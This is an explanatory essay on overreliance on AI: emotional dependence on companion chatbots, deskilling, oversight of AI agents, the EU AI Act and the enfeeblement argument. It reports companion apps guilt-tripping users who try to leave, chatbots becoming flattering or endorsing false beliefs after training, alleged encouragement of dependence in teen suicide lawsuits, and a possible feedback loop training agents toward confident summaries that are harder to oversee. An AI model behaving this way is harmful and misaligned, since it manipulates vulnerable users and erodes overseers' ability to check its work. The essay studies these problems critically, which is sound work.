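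Payment probably explains only part of the improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer, deducted ten for each wrong one and gave nothing for "I don't know". Across three experiments, this raised accuracy with AI from 7–11% to 14–17%. People without AI got 27–33% right for the same stakes. Those with AI still answered "I don't know" at most 8% of the time. The amounts were tiny, so a larger penalty might do more.

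Feedback looks more powerful, since it made a large difference without any payment in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. It is also the remedy people are least likely to have when they need it. An employer could provide feedback by mixing cases with known answers into the work, but this would be hard to arrange for someone asking about a rash at home.

Easy access to other sources is a limited remedy for overtrust. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people a chatbot that answered three of six factual questions correctly, along with a button that opened a web search. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for every question, and 63 visited none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, whether or not the chatbot's answer was correct. Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy, but consulting another AI was. A second AI may be a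 useful check if it makes different mistakes from the first.

Cognitive forcing functions, such as asking people for their own answer first, reduced acceptance of wrong advice in the ingredient-choosing experiment described earlier, but they helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Such people were already better at resisting wrong answers in the studies by Jones and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave. These functions may therefore be least helpful to the people most prone to accepting wrong answers. They also slow everyone down, including the many times the AI is right, and can lead people to reject good advice.

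Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, suggest interrupting people only when their behaviour indicates a problem. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people doing three tasks with a chatbot that included planted falsehoods. People who let more of the falsehoods through tended to skip the task description and paste in whole passages. Some of them hesitated over a false claim, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it anyway. A warning at that point could cost much less than a delay before every answer, if software can recognize the pattern reliably in other tasks. (Explanations, the most obvious alternative, often make people accept more advice of both kinds.)

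### Needing a chatbot's company

Emotional dependence means needing an AI system for comfort or company to a degree that harms the user. It doesn't require any false belief. Someone may know that a companion chatbot is software, and accept no wrong answers from it, yet lose sleep and neglect friends to keep talking to it. Attachment alone isn't dependence, since many people are fond of a chatbot and come to no harm.

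Attachment also makes users vulnerable to a company's product decisions. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users described the change as losing a friend, and after widespread complaints the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people.

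Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer characters with names and personalities that are available at any hour and never need anything in return. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to make leaving difficult. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. Roughly four in ten replies used a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

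A chatbot can become flattering without anyone planning it, because people tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Jones and colleagues found that chatbots that flattered people in their first message were more likely to persuade them. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

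Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that reliability fell most when users expressed vulnerability. The drop occurred even though the instructions for making replies warmer said to leave every fact unchanged.

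Users may not make up for this by being more careful. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants used a chatbot that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Their odds of agreeing with it when it was wrong were about twice those of participants who used a neutral chatbot, although the study did not detect a drop in their accuracy. A distressed person who turns to a warm chatbot may therefore get worse answers and be more likely to accept them.

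### Does chatbot use make people lonelier?

The best evidence comes from a four-week randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 981 people to nine groups, which differed in whether ChatGPT used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and in whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average and together sent more than 300,000 messages.

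The voices and topics had mixed and mostly small effects. The clearest pattern was that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialized less and showed more emotional dependence. The researchers randomized only the kind of conversation, so people whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Every group also used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been more or less lonely without it.

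Surveying each person only once can't settle this either. If people who use AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others, that could easily be because lonely people are more likely to turn to AI for company.

Some experiments find that AI companions help people feel less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to different activities and measured loneliness before and after. A short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos. In another study, over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after each day's session. Feeling heard seemed to account for much of the benefit.

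These results are compatible with the MIT trial. Talking to a chatbot can comfort someone that evening even if doing so for a year leaves them with fewer friends, and a week is too short to find out whether it does. The effect probably also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A housebound widower who would otherwise talk to nobody has much less to lose than a teenager who stops going out.

### Garcia and Raine

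Two American lawsuits concern teenagers who died by suicide after long use of chatbots. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, filed in October 2024, Megan Garcia alleged that the company behind Character.AI had designed a product that drew her 14-year-old son into harmful emotional dependence and contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, finding only that they could support a case if true, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial on whether the chatbot had caused the death.

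In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to depend on it, drew him away from his family and failed to protect him when he was in danger. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had ruled on the cause of his death by then.

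Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The break may help, but many users who are attached to a chatbot already know it is an AI, just as Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program.

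## Ceding judgment: lost skills, AI agents and human oversight

People who know they are using a machine and don't overtrust it can still lose the ability to do the work themselves because they no longer practise it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how this happens in industrial plants and cockpits.

The argument starts with designers who think human operators are unreliable, and so automate as much of the operators' work as they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

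Even highly motivated people can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so plants need automatic alarms. Someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators often can't check the computer's decisions either, because it decides faster than a person could and uses more information than a person could handle.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching screens, an experienced operator may become inexperienced again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and someone who hasn't been controlling it lacks a current picture of what it is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that picture. Operators also usually take over when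 something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal.

Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would not have those skills. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Reliable automation gives operators few real faults to learn from, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

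### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The original fault in the readings lasted about a minute at most. But according to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, one co-pilot pulled the nose up sharply and the aircraft stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

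The co-pilots had never trained at high altitude in manual handling or the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The BEA also named other causes: the cockpit displays didn't make it clear that the speed readings disagreed, surprise disrupted the co-pilots' teamwork, and nobody had corrected earlier crews' repeated failure to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either co-pilot mentioning it, then stopped because the measured speed had become too low for the system to work. When one of them later correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

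The BEA doubted that airline training built or maintained the skills needed to recognize a stall. It didn't find that the co-pilots had once been able to handle such an emergency and had lost the ability by relying on the autopilot. The accident still fits much of Bainbridge's argument, since automation had left the pilots with a rare and difficult task they had hardly practised.

### Evidence that skill fades

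*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still fly well by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. This suggests that Bainbridge's argument applies more to mental skills than to manual ones, at least for pilots.

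The best-known evidence about AI comes from four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 experienced doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after the software arrived. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after they had become familiar with the software, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

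The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop. The clinics' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors seeing different patients might have found fewer adenomas even if AI had not been introduced.

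Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it, although this difference could be due to chance. In randomized trials, by contrast, such software raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. The doctors may have become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, but a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern, which is another reason for caution.

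Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to forget how to spot a growth. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and looked less carefully without them, which might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. The researchers later called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials. The evidence on colonoscopy is mixed, since an editorial about another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results a "reassuring signal".

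### Students who practised with a chatbot

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people learning in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving away the answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

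During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the tutoring group did about as well as the group without AI. The students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. The exam came soon after practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the harm lasts, but random assignment makes it much better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study.

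*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) calls this second problem "upskilling inhibition" and reserves "deskilling" for the loss of an existing skill. A doctor who has lost a skill can practise again and may remember what good work looks like, but a trainee who has always used AI has no earlier ability to recover. Trainees also need experienced people to teach them, so a profession could lose a skill as its older members retire, even if none of them got worse at it. Natali and colleagues acknowledge that conclusive evidence of either problem in medicine is limited.

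Some skills may not be worth keeping. In a letter responding to the colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who search less for growths may turn their attention to other parts of the examination, such as checking blind spots. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it.

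This seems right in principle, though it can be hard to predict which skills people will need. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it obsolete. In 2015 it brought the subject back, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites.

### Handing over whole tasks

An AI agent carries out many steps of a task with little direction, so its user sees fewer of the choices it makes. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that gives an agent the job of finding and hiring staff. The agent screens applications, conducts interviews, decides whom to hire and then analyses the new hires' performance. Even if a manager had to approve each appointment, they might never see the applicants the agent had screened out, and they would depend on the agent's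 own analysis to find out whether it had chosen well.

In most of the experiments described earlier, people judged one recommendation at a time and could at least try to work out the answer themselves. Someone checking an agent's finished work may have to redo much of it to judge it properly, and people usually use an agent to avoid doing that work.

Chan and colleagues expect people to use AI agents even for high-stakes legal and financial matters, because hiring a person may become slow and expensive by comparison. Users who lack expertise may not notice when an agent malfunctions. If they do notice, they may be unable to stop the agent without causing other failures or falling behind their competitors.

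The paper assesses several ways to make agents' activities more visible. A bank, for example, could use an identifier attached to an agent's actions to recognise that it was dealing with an AI agent and see who was responsible for the agent. Real-time monitoring could pause an unusually large payment until the user confirmed it. Activity logs could help investigators work out afterwards what went wrong, and could reveal problems that emerge slowly, such as bias in hiring.

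These measures would help regulators and the companies that run agents, but they'd do less for a user who has to decide whether a particular plan is sensible. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents can automatically keep detailed records of what they do, but work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Software would therefore have to do most of the monitoring, which brings back Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm isn't working. Detailed logs also threaten privacy, because the records of an agent that handles someone's email and money reveal a lot about that person. People who run agents on their own computers could avoid many of these measures.

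### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents makes oversight difficult, and that long use makes people worse at it.

Their case about design is strong. An agent may repeatedly ask for permission to continue while its user is trying to work on something else. To answer properly, the user has to follow the agent's plan, understand its tools and foresee what might go wrong, often from long and rapidly changing records. Many users get "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is what one would expect from the complacency experiments, since most requests are harmless and the user has other work to do.

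Mitchell and colleagues have less evidence for their claim that, with long use, "oversight degrades the overseer". They rely partly on programmers' own accounts and on a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity. The programmers may be describing boredom, and lower connectivity during assisted writing doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. The colonoscopy and classroom studies make the claim plausible, but neither involved people overseeing agents.

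They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired users who approve anything fluent will reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agents could then become harder to oversee without anyone intending it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate what it finds, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This answer is reasonable for now, although people may adapt better if the technology starts to change more slowly.

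Mitchell and colleagues' most useful suggestion is probably to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. A missed error is direct evidence that oversight is failing, and an employer could respond by giving the reviewer a break or retraining. They also suggest having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from approval, and requiring people to regularly do the underlying work without AI. Most of these measures take time, which reduces the savings from using an agent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers' performance is also a form of workplace surveillance.

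### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and should be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, and suited to the context.

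Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to reject or reverse its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The article names automation bias and requires that the system enable overseers to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

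The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness and the power to override are unlikely to be enough. Participants in Skitka's flight simulator knew the aid could fail but usually followed its wrong instructions anyway, and teaching people about automation bias only partly helped. Overriding helps only if people do it in the right cases, which the people judging used-car prices often failed to do. Requiring two people to check may help more, though adding a second crew member made no difference in the simulator. The Act's requirement that they check separately is sensible, because two people working together may each leave the checking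 to the other.

The article requires oversight to be effective, and a separate article requires organizations using these systems to assign the work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator could reasonably interpret this as a duty to test whether overseers catch errors. But a company might try to comply by providing only a warning about automation bias, a training course and a stop button. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that policies requiring human oversight can make faulty systems look acceptable while people fail to provide the promised protection. He would require government agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. This would also be a good test for private companies, at least where mistakes can seriously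 harm people.

### The enfeeblement argument

Some researchers worry that these effects could add up until humanity as a whole can no longer manage without AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this "enfeeblement". The argument has four premises:

1. Delegating work and decisions to AI benefits the person or organization that does it.
2. Competition rewards those who delegate more.
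3. Human skills and institutions decay when people stop using them.
4. Once they have decayed, people will find it hard to take back control.

None of this requires an AI system to be hostile, or even to make many mistakes. Each premise is open to objections, however.

Delegation isn't always worthwhile. Checking an agent's work can take more effort than doing it, especially where errors are serious and hard to see, and people often want to make a decision themselves even if they'd make it less well. But this objection weakens as AI improves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models were writing over 90% of the company's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

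Competition operates within rules, and governments can change them. Airlines compete on cost but still carry two pilots, because regulators require it of all of them. This argument is strong where one authority covers all the competitors. It is weaker between countries, particularly in military matters, where each may fear that another will delegate decisions to AI first.

People may also keep or even improve their skills. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) found that professional Go players made better decisions after AI programs surpassed them. But Go players still have to win without a computer's help. Most offices don't test unaided skill this way, and if employers stop rewarding it, fewer people will spend years acquiring it.

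Societies have relearned neglected skills before, as the Naval Academy did with celestial navigation. Taking back control from an AI system could be harder, because people would first have to recognize that it was making bad decisions, and they might not if they had lost the expertise to judge them. Societies also depend permanently on electricity, but they keep control because a grid doesn't decide who gets a loan or which evidence a minister sees. Chan and colleagues add that whole societies could come to depend on agents for government services and infrastructure, which would make switching them off very disruptive.

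The premises about decay and recovery are the least certain, because the evidence for lost skill comes from studies of small groups over short periods. The argument is still a good reason to keep some people and institutions that can work without AI, because keeping them would be much cheaper than trying to rebuild them later.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately hand over decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it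 decide would lead to deaths. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should largely replace human drivers once statistics prove them safer.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

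An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei then denied the report's implication, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he believed in surrendering human free will and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

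Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is reasonable, since someone can consistently want AI to drive cars and oppose letting it make laws. But the enfeeblement argument is mostly about tasks. A benefits office could keep human officials legally responsible for every decision while AI investigated each claim and drafted each ruling. If the officials could no longer recognize a bad ruling, the office would have given up much of its judgment, even though nobody had decided that AI should govern.
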